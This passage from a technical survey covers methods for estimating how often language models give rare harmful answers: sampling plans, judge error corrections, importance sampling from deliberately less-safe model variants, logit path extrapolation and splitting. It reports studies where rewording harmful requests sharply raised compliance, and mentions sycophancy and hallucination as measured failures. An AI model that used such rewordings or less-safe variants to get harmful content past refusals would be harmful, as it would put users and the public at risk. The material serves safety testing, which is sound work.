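When n draws produce no harmful outputs, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is about 3.7/n. The upper limit is higher than 3/n because the two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With a count of zero, the interval depends only on n, so 10 million draws would almost always give the same interval for a model with a true rate of 10⁻⁸ as for one with a true rate of 10⁻¹², a 10,000-fold difference in risk. A guaranteed lower bound from a search can at least show that the risk is above zero.

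Zero counts also make it hard to compare temperatures. Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers to one prompt and found no harmful ones at T = 0.7 and four at T = 1. If they took the same number of samples at each temperature and the risk was the same, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that all four harmful answers came from T = 1.

### How many draws to plan

To estimate a rate, a tester needs enough harmful answers to count. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, set the margin of error as a fraction ε of the rate itself, since a margin of one in a thousand is useless for a rate of one in a million. The standard approximation then gives

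$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,(1-p)}{\varepsilon^2\,p}$$

For a small p, the expected number of harmful answers, n × p, is about 3.84/ε² whatever the rate.

| Margin of error | Harmful answers needed | Draws at a rate of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 15 | 15 million |
| ±40% | 24 | 24 million |
| ±20% | 96 | 96 million |
| ±10% | 384 | 380 million |

The approximate interval is slightly too narrow. McGrath and Burke calculate that, at a margin of ±50%, it contains the true rate 93.3% of the time instead of 95%. The exact interval is wider, so a margin of ±40% requires 34 million draws instead of 24 million. With 15 harmful answers, the exact interval runs from 44% below the estimate to 65% above it.

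The formula requires a guess at the rate before the test. If the true rate is ten times lower than the guess, 15 million draws will produce one or two harmful answers instead of 15. The guess can easily be this far off when a tester changes the temperature. In the twelve-opening example, lowering T from 0.8 to 0.7 cuts the harmful probability about tenfold, so a test planned for T = 0.8 would be far too small at T = 0.7.

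The cost can be modest for small models. In Broadwater's example, generating and judging 11,250 answers costs $0.95. At that price, 15 million draws would cost about $1,300, and estimating a rate of one in a billion with the same precision would cost about $1.3 million. Larger models and human reviewers would increase these costs.

### More queries or more answers per query

A budget of 15 million answers could cover 15 million queries once each or 15,000 queries a thousand times each. The better split depends on how much the risk varies between queries. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the variance of a test score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from the randomness of the answers. For N queries with K answers each, the variance of the estimated tail rate is

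$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{K}\right) = \frac{K\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{NK}$$

The between-query variance σ_b² is the variance of the query-level risk Q across traffic. The within-query variance σ_w² is the average of Q(1 − Q). For a fixed total of NK answers, the right-hand side is smallest when K = 1, so it is best to sample as many queries as possible, with one answer each.

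The loss from repeating queries is the design effect, a formula from survey sampling that *GYROval* (2026) applies to language model tests:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho\,(K-1), \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent draws that would be equally informative. If every query carries the same risk, ρ is zero and repeated answers to one query are as informative as answers to different queries. In the earlier example, where one query in 10,000 accounts for the entire tail rate of one in a million, ρ is about 0.01. The table shows the effect on a sample of 15 million answers.

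| Queries | Answers per query | Equivalent independent draws | Chance that the sample has no risky query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 1 | 15 million | practically zero |
| 1.5 million | 10 | 13.8 million | practically zero |
| 150,000 | 100 | 7.5 million | practically zero |
| 15,000 | 1,000 | 1.4 million | 22% |
| 1,500 | 10,000 | 150,000 | 86% |

Repeats make more sense when queries are expensive, for example because someone has to remove personal information from each one. If a new query costs $c_q$ and each answer costs $c_a$, the most efficient number of answers per query is

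$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_q}{c_a}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

In this example the variance ratio σ_w²/σ_b² is 99, so if adding a query takes as many resources as sampling an answer, the best number of answers per query is about ten. If the list of queries is fixed, more answers always help somewhat, but Miller points out that the gain becomes small once σ_w²/K is far below σ_b², which here takes many hundreds of answers per query.

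Real queries can differ in risk much more than in this example, even when they ask for the same thing. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to get around refusals. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated risk was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of 25 rewordings. A thousand sampled answers to the original wording would probably have included no harmful ones.

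Rewordings of the same query are not independent samples of traffic, nor are several messages from one conversation, so the tester should treat each such group as a cluster when calculating the standard error. Miller found that accounting for clusters tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage.

### Errors by the judge

Let f be the share of harmless answers that the judge flags and s the share of harmful answers it catches. At a tail rate r, the share of all answers it flags is

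$$m = s\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) uses this formula to measure how often Pinterest users see content that breaks the site's rules. It warns that false positives dominate when violations are rare. At a true rate of one in a million, 15 million draws contain about 15 harmful answers. A judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would also flag about 15,000 harmless answers, or 1,000 for each harmful one.

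Solving the formula for r gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$r = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds an interval that includes the uncertainty in f and s, which are estimated from answers labeled by people. This works well for ordinary test scores but not for very rare harms. With 10,000 labeled harmless answers, the standard error of f is about 0.03 percentage points, which is 300 times a harm rate of one in a million. To estimate that rate to within 50%, people would have to label about 15 billion harmless answers.

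Two-stage review avoids the subtraction. The judge screens every answer, and people read only the ones it flags, which in the example means about 15,000 answers instead of 15 million. The readers need to be very accurate, since wrongly confirming even 1% of the false alarms would add 150 false cases to the 15 real ones. A majority vote of three readers would reduce the 150 to about five if their mistakes were independent. But readers are likely to make mistakes on the same answers, because the judge's false alarms tend to be hard cases. Dobi and colleagues report that false alarms at Pinterest are usually borderline material and rarely plainly harmless.

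This review does not find the harmful answers that the judge missed. If the judge catches 20% of them, 15 million draws yield about three confirmed cases instead of 15, and 150 million yield about 30 instead of 150. More draws only narrow the interval around one fifth of the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of AI agents that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If such a judge flags no failures, we cannot put a limit on the true rate without separate data from human reviewers.

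If s, the share of harmful answers the judge catches, is known, the upper bound after n clean draws becomes 3/(s × n). With a judge that catches 20%, the tester therefore needs 15 million clean draws to reach the same bound that three million would give with a perfect judge. But measuring s requires harmful answers like those the deployed model gives, which the tester lacks. Harmful answers written for the purpose may be easier to catch, and reading random unflagged answers would turn up only about one missed case per million.

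Reviewers can find more harmful answers by reading more of the unflagged answers that a separate risk model scores as suspicious, then weighting each answer by the inverse of its chance of selection. Dobi and colleagues sample Pinterest content this way, which raised the share of violations in their samples 6- to 11-fold. The gain depends on the risk scores, and harmful answers that the model scores as harmless would remain as hard to find as before.

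### Common mistakes and their signs

A provider that tests with greedy decoding but deploys at T = 1 measures a different output distribution from the one its users sample. Nearly identical answers across repeated test runs are a sign of this. Some testers lower the temperature to make results less noisy, but Miller advises against it because the average can change too. In his example, a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly at T = 1 is spread evenly between one third and 1 across questions, so its average score is 67%. Greedy decoding correctly answers every question where that chance is above one half, which raises the score to 75%. The distortion is larger for harms that are rare on every query, because greedy decoding never produces them.

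One answer per query is enough to estimate an average over millions of queries, but it cannot show that any particular query is safe, since a second run produces a different list of failures. Sampling more answers per query should not change the expected average. Yet Broadwater reports safety scores of 0.978 for Gemma 3N E4B and 0.989 for GPT-OSS 20B with three answers per prompt, but failure rates of 19.5% and 7.8% with 100 answers. The paper attributes the contrast to the number of samples. Both tests used the same 90 prompts at T = 0. Under the paper's own scoring rules, Gemma's labels in the larger test correspond to a score of about 0.88 rather than 0.978, so the two tests probably graded answers differently.

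Tests at the default settings also miss the effect of settings that users change. Developers who access a model through an API can often choose the temperature. In the twelve-opening example, if 1% of traffic runs at T = 1.3 and the rest at 0.7, the overall rate is about 50 times as high as at 0.7 alone. A tester can detect this problem by checking whether production logs contain settings that the test never used. The tester can then sample each query from the logs together with its settings, and run a separate test at the riskiest settings the provider allows.

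Treating repeated answers to one query as independent samples of traffic can make a dangerous model look safe. The sample in the earlier example, with 15,000 queries and 1,000 answers to each, has a 22% chance of containing no risky query. All 15 million answers would then be harmless, and the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁷, a fifth of the true rate. The correct calculation counts each query as one trial, which raises the bound to 3/15,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁴.

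When most of the harmful answers come from a few queries, counting each answer as an independent event makes the estimated rate look more precise than it is. If 15 harmful answers come from only two queries, the evidence is closer to two independent events than to 15. The exact 95% interval for two events runs from about one eighth of the estimate to 3.6 times it.

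## Importance sampling and extrapolation from a less safe model

With direct sampling, a tester needs millions of answers to estimate a harmful-answer rate of one in a million, and nearly all of them are harmless. A model that often gives harmful answers would yield more information per answer, provided the tester can use its rate to estimate the deployed model's rate. In importance sampling, the tester does this by weighting each answer. In extrapolation, the tester measures the rate for a series of models between the less safe one and the deployed one, then extends the trend to the deployed model. Both methods have been tested mainly on single queries to small models at T = 1.

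### Weights that correct for a different model

The query-level risk is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by the probability q(x | c) of the same answer under another model leaves the sum unchanged:

$$Q_T(c) = \sum_x p_T(x \mid c)\,h(x;c) = \sum_x q(x \mid c)\,\frac{p_T(x \mid c)}{q(x \mid c)}\,h(x;c)$$

The sum on the right is an average over answers drawn from q, which is called the proposal. A tester therefore draws k answers from the proposal, has the judge score them, and computes

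$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,h(x_i;c), \qquad w_i = \frac{p_T(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)}$$

An answer's weight is its probability under the deployed model divided by its probability under the proposal. Suppose the deployed model has a one-in-a-million chance of answering a query harmfully, and the proposal makes every harmful answer 100,000 times as likely, so that 10% of its answers are harmful. Each harmful draw from the proposal then has a weight of 10⁻⁵. About 100 of 1,000 draws are harmful, so the estimate is about 100 × 10⁻⁵ / 1,000, or 10⁻⁶. Its standard error is 9.5% of the rate. Sampling directly from the deployed model would take about 110 million draws to reach the same precision.

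The estimate is unbiased if the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the deployed model can. If truncation removes a token from the proposal but not from the deployed model, the estimate leaves out all harmful answers that need the token, and nothing in the results shows the gap. The reverse causes no bias, because an answer that the deployed model cannot give gets a weight of zero. The tester also has to compute the deployed model's probabilities with its real temperature and truncation settings.

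### The ideal proposal and the effective sample size

The best possible proposal gives only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the deployed model:

$$q^*(x \mid c) = \frac{p_T(x \mid c)\,h(x;c)}{Q_T(c)}$$

Every draw from the ideal proposal distribution has a weight of exactly Q, the number the tester wants to find, so one draw would be enough. But constructing that distribution requires already knowing Q.

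Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error of a real proposal into two parts. If r is the share of its answers that are harmful, then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Q})}{Q^2} = \frac{1}{k}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

The first term is large when harmful draws are scarce. The second term depends on χ², which is zero if the proposal raises the probability of every harmful answer by the same factor and grows as the factors vary more.

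The second term can easily dominate. In the example, suppose the deployed model has two equally likely harmful answers, A and B. The proposal produces A 9.99% of the time and B only 0.01% of the time, so 10% of its answers are still harmful. But about 90% of runs with 1,000 draws never produce B and so estimate about half the true risk. Most of the remaining runs produce B once, with a weight of 0.005, and overestimate the risk more than fivefold. The average over many runs is correct, but the standard error of one run rises from 9.5% to about 158% of the true risk.

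The usual warning sign for uneven weights is the effective sample size. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, use a standard formula equivalent to

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of draws if all weights are equal and approaches 1 if one draw dominates. Computed over the harmful draws alone, it shows roughly how many independent harmful answers support the estimate. A low value is a reason to distrust the estimate, but the estimate can also be wrong when the value is high. In the runs that miss answer B, about 100 harmful draws all have the same weight, so the effective sample size is about 100 even though the estimate misses half the risk. Yang and colleagues warn that harmful answers neglected by the proposal have the largest weights and are also the least likely to appear in the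 sample.

### Sampling hot and reweighting

The deployed model at a higher temperature is an obvious proposal. It needs no second model, and it makes most rare harmful answers more likely. The difficulty is that the weight of an answer is a product over its tokens:

$$w(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} \frac{p_T(x_t \mid c, x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})}{p_S(x_t \mid c, x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})}$$

Here S is the higher temperature. The average weight is always 1. The average squared weight, or second moment, is roughly the number of draws at temperature S that equal one draw from the deployed model. If each token has a second moment of m, an answer of L tokens has a second moment of m^L.

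| Second moment per token | 10 tokens | 50 tokens | 200 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 7.3 | 145 |
| 1.02 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 52 | 20,000 |
| 1.05 | 1.6 | 11 | 17,000 | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1.10 | 2.6 | 117 | 2 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10²⁰ |

For small changes in temperature, the second moment per token is about 1 + Var(z)(1/T − 1/S)². In the example with twelve openings, sampling at temperature 1.3 to estimate a rate at temperature 1 gives 1.053. If every token were as uncertain as that opening, using draws at temperature 1 to estimate a rate at 0.9 would multiply the second moment by about 12 over 200 tokens. Real models are nearly certain of many tokens, which lowers the average per token, but real answers are often longer than 200 tokens.

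Sampling at a higher temperature can therefore require more draws than sampling directly. Raising T from 1 to 1.3 makes the harmful opening 19 times as likely. But if 200 more tokens follow, and each token's weight has a second moment of 1.05, the noise in those weights multiplies the number of draws needed by about 17,000. The tester would then need about 900 times as many draws at T = 1.3 as at T = 1.

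Raising the temperature also wastes samples on incoherent text. With the 100,000 junk tokens added to the example, 73% of 200-token answers at T = 1.3 would contain at least one junk token. Each junk token divides its answer's importance weight by about 75, so most of these answers contribute almost nothing to the estimate.

Other uses of temperature have the same problem. *Power-SMC* is designed to sample from the distribution in which temperature applies to the whole answer. Azizi and colleagues prove that, among proposals that depend only on earlier tokens, ordinary cooling to the matching temperature is the only one that removes the variation in weight from each token draw. The weights of whole answers still vary because some answers pass through more uncertain steps than others. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) uses weights to train a model for a new temperature, and reports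 that they can make the training loss highly variable.

A tester can avoid most of this noise by raising the temperature for only the first few tokens and sampling the rest at the deployed temperature. The later tokens then have the same probability under both models, so they do not change the weight. If the first token determines whether the answer is harmful, sampling only that token at T = 1.3 cuts the number of draws needed 19-fold. In the vocabulary with junk tokens, the reduction peaks at about 300-fold near T = 2.2. If a harmful answer instead begins with the path of seven mildly unlikely choices, sampling those seven tokens at T = 2 also cuts the number of draws about 300-fold.

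Raising the temperature only at the start gives no advantage when an answer turns harmful later. An agent that starts normally and deletes a file at its fortieth step would still do so about as rarely as before. The tester can raise the temperature for a later stretch instead, but only if they know where the harmful behavior is likely to begin. *Diffusion Language Model Parallel Decoding via Product-of-Experts Bridge* (2026) describes reweighting blocks of tokens drawn at several temperatures, but it does so to get more varied candidates. There appears to be no published test of using a higher-temperature proposal distribution to estimate rates of harmful output.

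### A less safe version as the proposal

A deliberately less safe version of the deployed model makes harmful answers more likely without spreading probability over every unlikely token. Angell and colleagues first tested 10,000 answers per request, more than three million per model, but still could not measure risks well below 10⁻⁴. They then built their estimator around a less safe model.

A version of the model that complies with every request would be a poor proposal, because its answers could differ greatly from the rare harmful answers the deployed model gives. Angell and colleagues therefore adjust how unsafe the version is and use two methods to keep it close to the deployed model.

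The first is mixing. At each step, the proposal combines the next-token probabilities of the less safe version, u, with those of the deployed model:

$$q(v) = (1-a)\,u(v) + a\,p(v)$$

When a > 0, the proposal can produce every token that the deployed model can. Mixing also limits how much one token can increase the weight, because p(v)/q(v) is at most 1/a.

The second is switching, in which the proposal writes only the first few tokens and the deployed model writes the rest. The later tokens leave the weight unchanged, as they do when only the opening is sampled at a higher temperature. If a is 0.5 and the switch comes after ten tokens, no weight can exceed 2¹⁰, or 1,024, however long the answer is. Switching relies on the deployed model continuing a harmful opening instead of correcting itself.

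To choose the degree of unsafety, the mixing share and the switching point, Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method. They draw answers under randomly chosen settings and then look for the settings φ that minimize

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,h(x_i;c)\,\ln q_\phi(x_i \mid c)$$

Only harmful answers count in this sum. The method picks the settings under which the harmful answers already found are most likely, giving more weight to answers that the deployed model would produce more often. It can score other settings without generating new answers. Angell and colleagues chose the settings using 10% of the requests, then used them for all requests.

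With 1,000 proposal draws per request, the estimates generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000 draws. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, not counting the draws used to select the proposal, and 500 draws were enough for risks of about 10⁻⁴. For every model, the selected proposal had a lower error than the alternatives tested.

The method also worked for failures on harmless queries. Angell and colleagues used 20 leading questions for sycophancy, where the model flatters or agrees with the user, and 20 for hallucination, where it makes up facts. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. The difference in accuracy was larger for sycophancy, the rarer failure.

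These comparisons provide little evidence about the rarest harms. Ten thousand direct draws cannot confirm a risk far below 10⁻⁴, and the comparison left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers. For any remaining request with a true risk below 10⁻⁴, the direct estimate must be too high, because even one harmful answer in 10,000 gives an estimate of 10⁻⁴. The paper also lists an estimate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4, which is too low for anyone to check by counting harmful answers.

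### Rewordings and new queries

The smaller sample size let Angell and colleagues run their rewording test on 309 requests, using 25 rewordings of each written by xAI's Grok-3. Rewording a request often changed its estimated risk by several orders of magnitude.

The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so Angell and colleagues checked the worst rewordings by direct sampling. The table shows the share of 100 requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 100 draws.

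| Model | Original wording | Worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

Chance therefore cannot explain the effect. But some rewordings softened the request, so part of the increase may come from requests that look more acceptable. In one example about disputing a credit card charge, the original request included the user's intent to trick the store, and the rewording left this out.

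Angell and colleagues then asked whether risks measured on some queries predict the worst risk among others. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

This is the formula for the probability of at least one harmful answer, with 1 − F(τ) in place of p. The researchers randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to an evaluation set and used it to predict the worst risk among the remaining 70%. The predictions were close at different thresholds.

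This is an easy version of the problem because a random split puts rewordings of the same request on both sides, so the unseen queries closely resemble the measured ones. The formula also assigns zero probability to any risk above the highest in the evaluation set, a limitation that extreme value forecasts try to overcome.

### How well the estimates hold up elsewhere

Liu and colleagues reran the estimator on Llama-3.1-8B with a total budget of 1,024 samples per run. They were comparing it with their own method, a form of splitting, so they are not neutral. The table shows averages over five runs for one prompt from each of three harm categories, alongside a direct estimate from 10,000 draws.

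| Category | Direct estimate | Harmful share of proposal draws | Effective sample size | Importance sampling estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.34% | 5.9 | 1.79% | 31% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 1.88% | 4.7 | 2.13% | 44% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.39% | 1.0 | 0.57% | 129% |

In two categories, the proposal model gave harmful answers less often than the model it was meant to help measure. Direct sampling with 1,024 draws would have had a standard error of about 19% for disinformation and 16% for hate and harassment, so importance sampling was the worse choice. The harmful answers were also common enough to count directly, which makes this a poor test of a method for rare ones.

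In a second test, Liu and colleagues estimated the probability of a rarer event, a toxic story from a small story-writing model. The true probability was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. About 45% of the proposal's stories were toxic, but the standard deviation of the estimates across runs was three times the true probability, slightly more than direct sampling would give with the same number of draws. A proposal can produce many harmful answers and still give a poor estimate if their weights are very uneven.

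Changing the definition of harm can also cause error. For a different story prompt, Liu and colleagues reused the same draws with lower toxicity thresholds, which counted more stories as toxic. The error rose from 3% at the original threshold to 58% at the lowest, where the estimate was less than half the true rate. The proposal had concentrated on stories that met the original definition and rarely produced the milder stories that counted only under the lower thresholds. A tester who changes the judge or threshold should therefore select a new proposal.

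Selecting a proposal also requires harmful answers to learn from. Yang and colleagues point out that finding them is itself a rare-event problem when the rate is very low. Their method trains a copy of the model with a separate signal that rises as the event gets closer, so it needs no examples of the event. They tested it mainly on whether a chosen token appears in a text of 10 to 50 tokens, because the true probability can then be calculated accurately even at 10⁻⁹. They used GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷. With 128 draws after training, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability, averaged over events. For events between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method used over 800 times less compute than direct sampling, including training.

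The saving shrank for more complicated events. When three chosen tokens had to appear in any order, it was at most 11-fold, and for the more common of these events training used more compute than it saved. Harmful meaning can be expressed in far more ways than a set of three tokens, and Yang and colleagues did not test it. They also did not compare their method with Angell and colleagues' estimator, so there is no direct evidence of which works better on harmful answers.

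Both methods need access to the model's weights, so only developers and their close partners can use them, except on open models. Angell and colleagues studied only single-turn queries to models that do not reason before answering. They describe an extension to conversations, but the importance weights then multiply over every turn, and a simulated user has to write the messages between the model's replies.

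Their estimates also apply only to T = 1. To estimate the risk at another temperature, a tester could keep the openings sampled from the less safe model, recalculate their weights using the deployed model's probabilities at the new temperature, and have the deployed model finish each answer at that temperature. The identity guarantees an unbiased result, but no one appears to have tested how much the estimates would vary.

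### Extrapolating along a path between two models

Pernice and Aranguri (2026) avoid weights altogether. Their method, logit path extrapolation, uses a series of models between the deployed one and a less safe variant. At each token, the software mixes the logits of the two:

$$z_\alpha = \alpha\,z_{\text{deployed}} + (1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{variant}}$$

At α = 1 this is the deployed model, and at α = 0 it is the variant. Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls in roughly a straight line as α rises, once the rate is well below 100%. The procedure is as follows:

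1. Start at α = 0.95 and lower it in steps of 0.05, with 10 runs at each step, until the model complies in at least half of them.
2. Go back toward α = 1 with up to 100 runs per step, and stop when none of them complies.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the measured rates and extend it to α = 1.

If the model complies 30% of the time at α = 0.6 and 3% at α = 0.7, the rate falls tenfold per step, and the line gives 3 × 10⁻⁵ at α = 1. Extrapolation magnifies small errors. With 100 runs at each α, 3% is only three compliant answers, and getting six instead would raise the extrapolated rate 16-fold, to about 5 × 10⁻⁴. Fitting more than two points reduces this error but does not remove it.

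When one early choice between two tokens decides whether the model complies, the straight line follows from the logits. The gap between the two tokens' logits changes linearly with α, so the log odds of complying do too, and for small probabilities the log odds are nearly equal to the log probability. For longer answers that can turn harmful in many ways, the line is only an observed pattern.

Pernice and Aranguri tested logit path extrapolation on Qwen 3 4B at T = 1. They used prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and kept only those that produced no compliant answers in 100 runs. The task was to distinguish prompts that produced at least one compliant answer in 100,000 runs from those that produced none. Logit path extrapolation needed up to 30 times fewer runs than direct sampling to do this equally well, and it did better than importance sampling.

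This test measures how well the method ranks prompts, so the score would be the same if every extrapolated rate were ten times too high. The importance sampling in the comparison drew only from the variant, without the mixing, switching and selection that Angell and colleagues use. The result therefore does not show that extrapolation beats their full method, or that the extrapolated rates are accurate enough to calculate the number of harmful answers per day.

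*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a version that requires less computation because it estimates both the failure rate and its slope from answers at a single point on such a path. The tester uses the token probabilities recorded during sampling to calculate how the probability of each failure would change with a small move along the path. The method then extends the tangent to the model of interest. This assumes that the slope stays about the same all the way, which the tester cannot check with only one measured point.

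### When the variant fails differently

A critic of logit path extrapolation objected that the less safe variant may fail in different ways from the deployed model. Suppose the deployed model insults users with one word once in a million answers and with another word once in 100,000. The variant uses the first word constantly and the second hardly ever. As the tester mixes in more of the variant, only the first insult becomes common enough to count. Extrapolating its trend back to the deployed model gives a rate of one in a million, but the true rate of insults is 11 in a million.

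The critic suggested capping the ratio of any token's probability under the mixture to its probability under the deployed model. Pernice and Aranguri liked the idea but replied that it was closer to importance sampling, since it is a way to build a proposal distribution. The critic agreed that this was the original intention, but thought the cap might also help extrapolation if the relationship stayed linear with the cap in place.

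That reply does not answer the objection to extrapolation. Importance sampling can also miss the second insult in a small sample, but with enough draws the insult eventually appears and its large weight corrects the estimate. With extrapolation, more runs along the path would only measure the wrong trend more precisely. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the method needs a variant in which the behavior is common, and that the straight line may not hold in other settings. A tester can check for the problem by repeating the extrapolation with a second variant made in a different way. If the two results disagree, at least one is wrong, though agreement does not prove that both are right.

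### Temperature as the path

A tester could also measure the rate of harmful answers at high temperatures, where they are common enough to count, and extrapolate to the deployed temperature. This doesn't require a less safe model or access to logits, so it could work through any API that lets the user set the temperature.

Dividing logits by T is a special case of mixing them, in which the variant gives every token a logit of zero and α = 1/T. This variant picks every token uniformly at random, so it produces gibberish rather than harmful answers. That makes the objection about different failures even more serious here.

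The earlier examples show when extrapolation could work. For each row of the table, we can plot the logarithm of the rate against 1/T, draw a straight line through the points for T = 3 and T = 2, and extend it to predict the rate at T = 0.7.

| Example | Rate at T = 3 | Rate at T = 2 | Predicted at T = 0.7 | True at T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve openings | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
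| With 100,000 junk tokens | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| One query in a million has a harmful top opening | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

In the first case, the tester could predict a rate of about one in 760 million to within a factor of two by counting events no rarer than one in 5,100. With junk tokens, the prediction is 500,000 times too high, because at T = 3 the junk takes probability away from the harmful opening. Truncation could remove the junk, but it has to keep the same tokens at every temperature, as top-k does. In the last case, the prediction is about 300 times too low. The high-temperature measurements reflect the many queries with a rare harmful opening, but at T = 0.7 nearly all the harm comes from the few queries whose most likely opening is harmful. Extrapolating each query separately would avoid this error.

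The lower bounds that Nazeri and colleagues computed for real models are mixed evidence. They followed a straight line in 1/T for the Phi-4 request but not for the two Llama requests, and the true risks may behave differently from the bounds.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) come closest to using such a path. One of their experiments biases sampling according to each text's total log-probability, which amounts to changing the temperature of the whole text, and then reweights the samples to T = 1. They studied a story-writing model with 8 million parameters and measured how probable its texts were, not whether they were harmful.

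Extrapolating from higher temperatures therefore remains untested as a way to estimate rates of harmful output. A provider could test it with little compute on queries that have a risk of about one in 1,000 at the deployed temperature, by predicting each risk from samples at higher temperatures and then counting harmful answers at the deployed one. Success would support using the method for somewhat rarer harms, but not for rates many orders of magnitude lower, where slight curvature in the trend could make the prediction badly wrong.

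## Splitting and tilted sampling

Importance sampling depends on a proposal that gives harmful answers in roughly the right proportions, and a poor proposal can make the estimate less accurate than simple counting would. Two methods from physics avoid this problem by having the deployed model write every token. Splitting copies partial answers that seem to be turning harmful, so the model continues them more often. Tilted sampling repeatedly rewrites the end of an answer and tends to keep the versions that score higher for harm. Other methods search over queries instead of answers.

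### A one-in-a-million event in six steps

Suppose one answer in a million to a query is harmful, and every harmful answer passes through six stages. One in ten answers reaches the first stage, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on. If s scores how far an answer has gone, $L_1$ to $L_6$ are the scores that mark the stages, and $L_0$ is below every score, then

$$P(s \ge L_6) = \prod_{k=1}^{6} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}) = 0.1^6 = 10^{-6}$$

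The tester starts 1,000 answers and finds that 103 reach the first stage. The software copies these 103 answers until there are 1,000 again, and the model continues each copy separately. If the fractions that pass the six stages are 0.103, 0.096, 0.110, 0.094, 0.101 and 0.098, the estimated probability that an answer passes all six is their product, 1.01 × 10⁻⁶.

Each fraction has a standard error of about 9.5% of its value, and their product has a standard error of about 23%. Direct sampling would need about 18.5 million answers for the same precision, while splitting continued only 6,000 partial answers. The 23% is a best case, because it is calculated as if all survivors of a stage had the same chance of reaching the next. If ten of the 103 survivors lead to most of the later harm, random variation in how often those ten are copied adds to the error.

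Splitting also helps only when harm develops in stages. The path of seven two-way choices from the earlier calculation is ideal, since the model takes the less likely token 12% of the time at each choice. With 1,000 partial answers at each choice, the standard error is again about 23%, and direct sampling would need 57 million answers to match it. The harmful opening among twelve has almost the same total probability, but the model selects it in a single draw. There are no intermediate steps at which to copy promising partial answers, so splitting does no better than direct sampling. Importance sampling works well in that case because the proposal only has to make one token more likely.

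### The weighted ensemble method

Liu and colleagues adapted a form of splitting that physicists have used since 1996 to simulate how proteins bind. It does not require every harmful answer to pass the same stages. It works as follows:

1. Start N empty answers, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Extend each one by a fixed number of tokens with the unmodified model.
3. Sort the partial answers into groups by a progress signal, which is any measurement that might indicate how likely they are to end in harm.
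4. Give every occupied group about the same number of places. Fill the places by drawing from the group's partial answers at random, in proportion to their weights. The same one can be drawn several times or not at all.
5. Give each copy a weight equal to the group's total weight divided by its number of places.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of the harmful ones.

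Suppose that 10 of 1,000 partial answers look suspicious. After step 5, there are 500 suspicious copies with a weight of 0.00002 each and 500 ordinary ones with a weight of 0.00198 each. If 25 suspicious copies end in harm and no ordinary ones do, the estimated risk is 25 × 0.00002, or 5 × 10⁻⁴. If every suspicious partial answer has the same 5% chance of ending in harm, the standard error is about 38% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need about 14,000 answers to match that precision.

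The estimate is unbiased because copying does not change the expected weight of any partial answer. If partial answer i has weight $w_i$, and its group has total weight $W_b$ and $n_b$ places, its expected total weight after copying is

$$n_b \times \frac{w_i}{W_b} \times \frac{W_b}{n_b} = w_i$$

The first two factors give the expected number of copies, and the third is the weight of each. The progress signal does not appear in the result, so even a useless signal leaves the estimate correct on average. The tester also never has to compute an answer's probability, and only needs to apply the deployed temperature and truncation while extending the answers.

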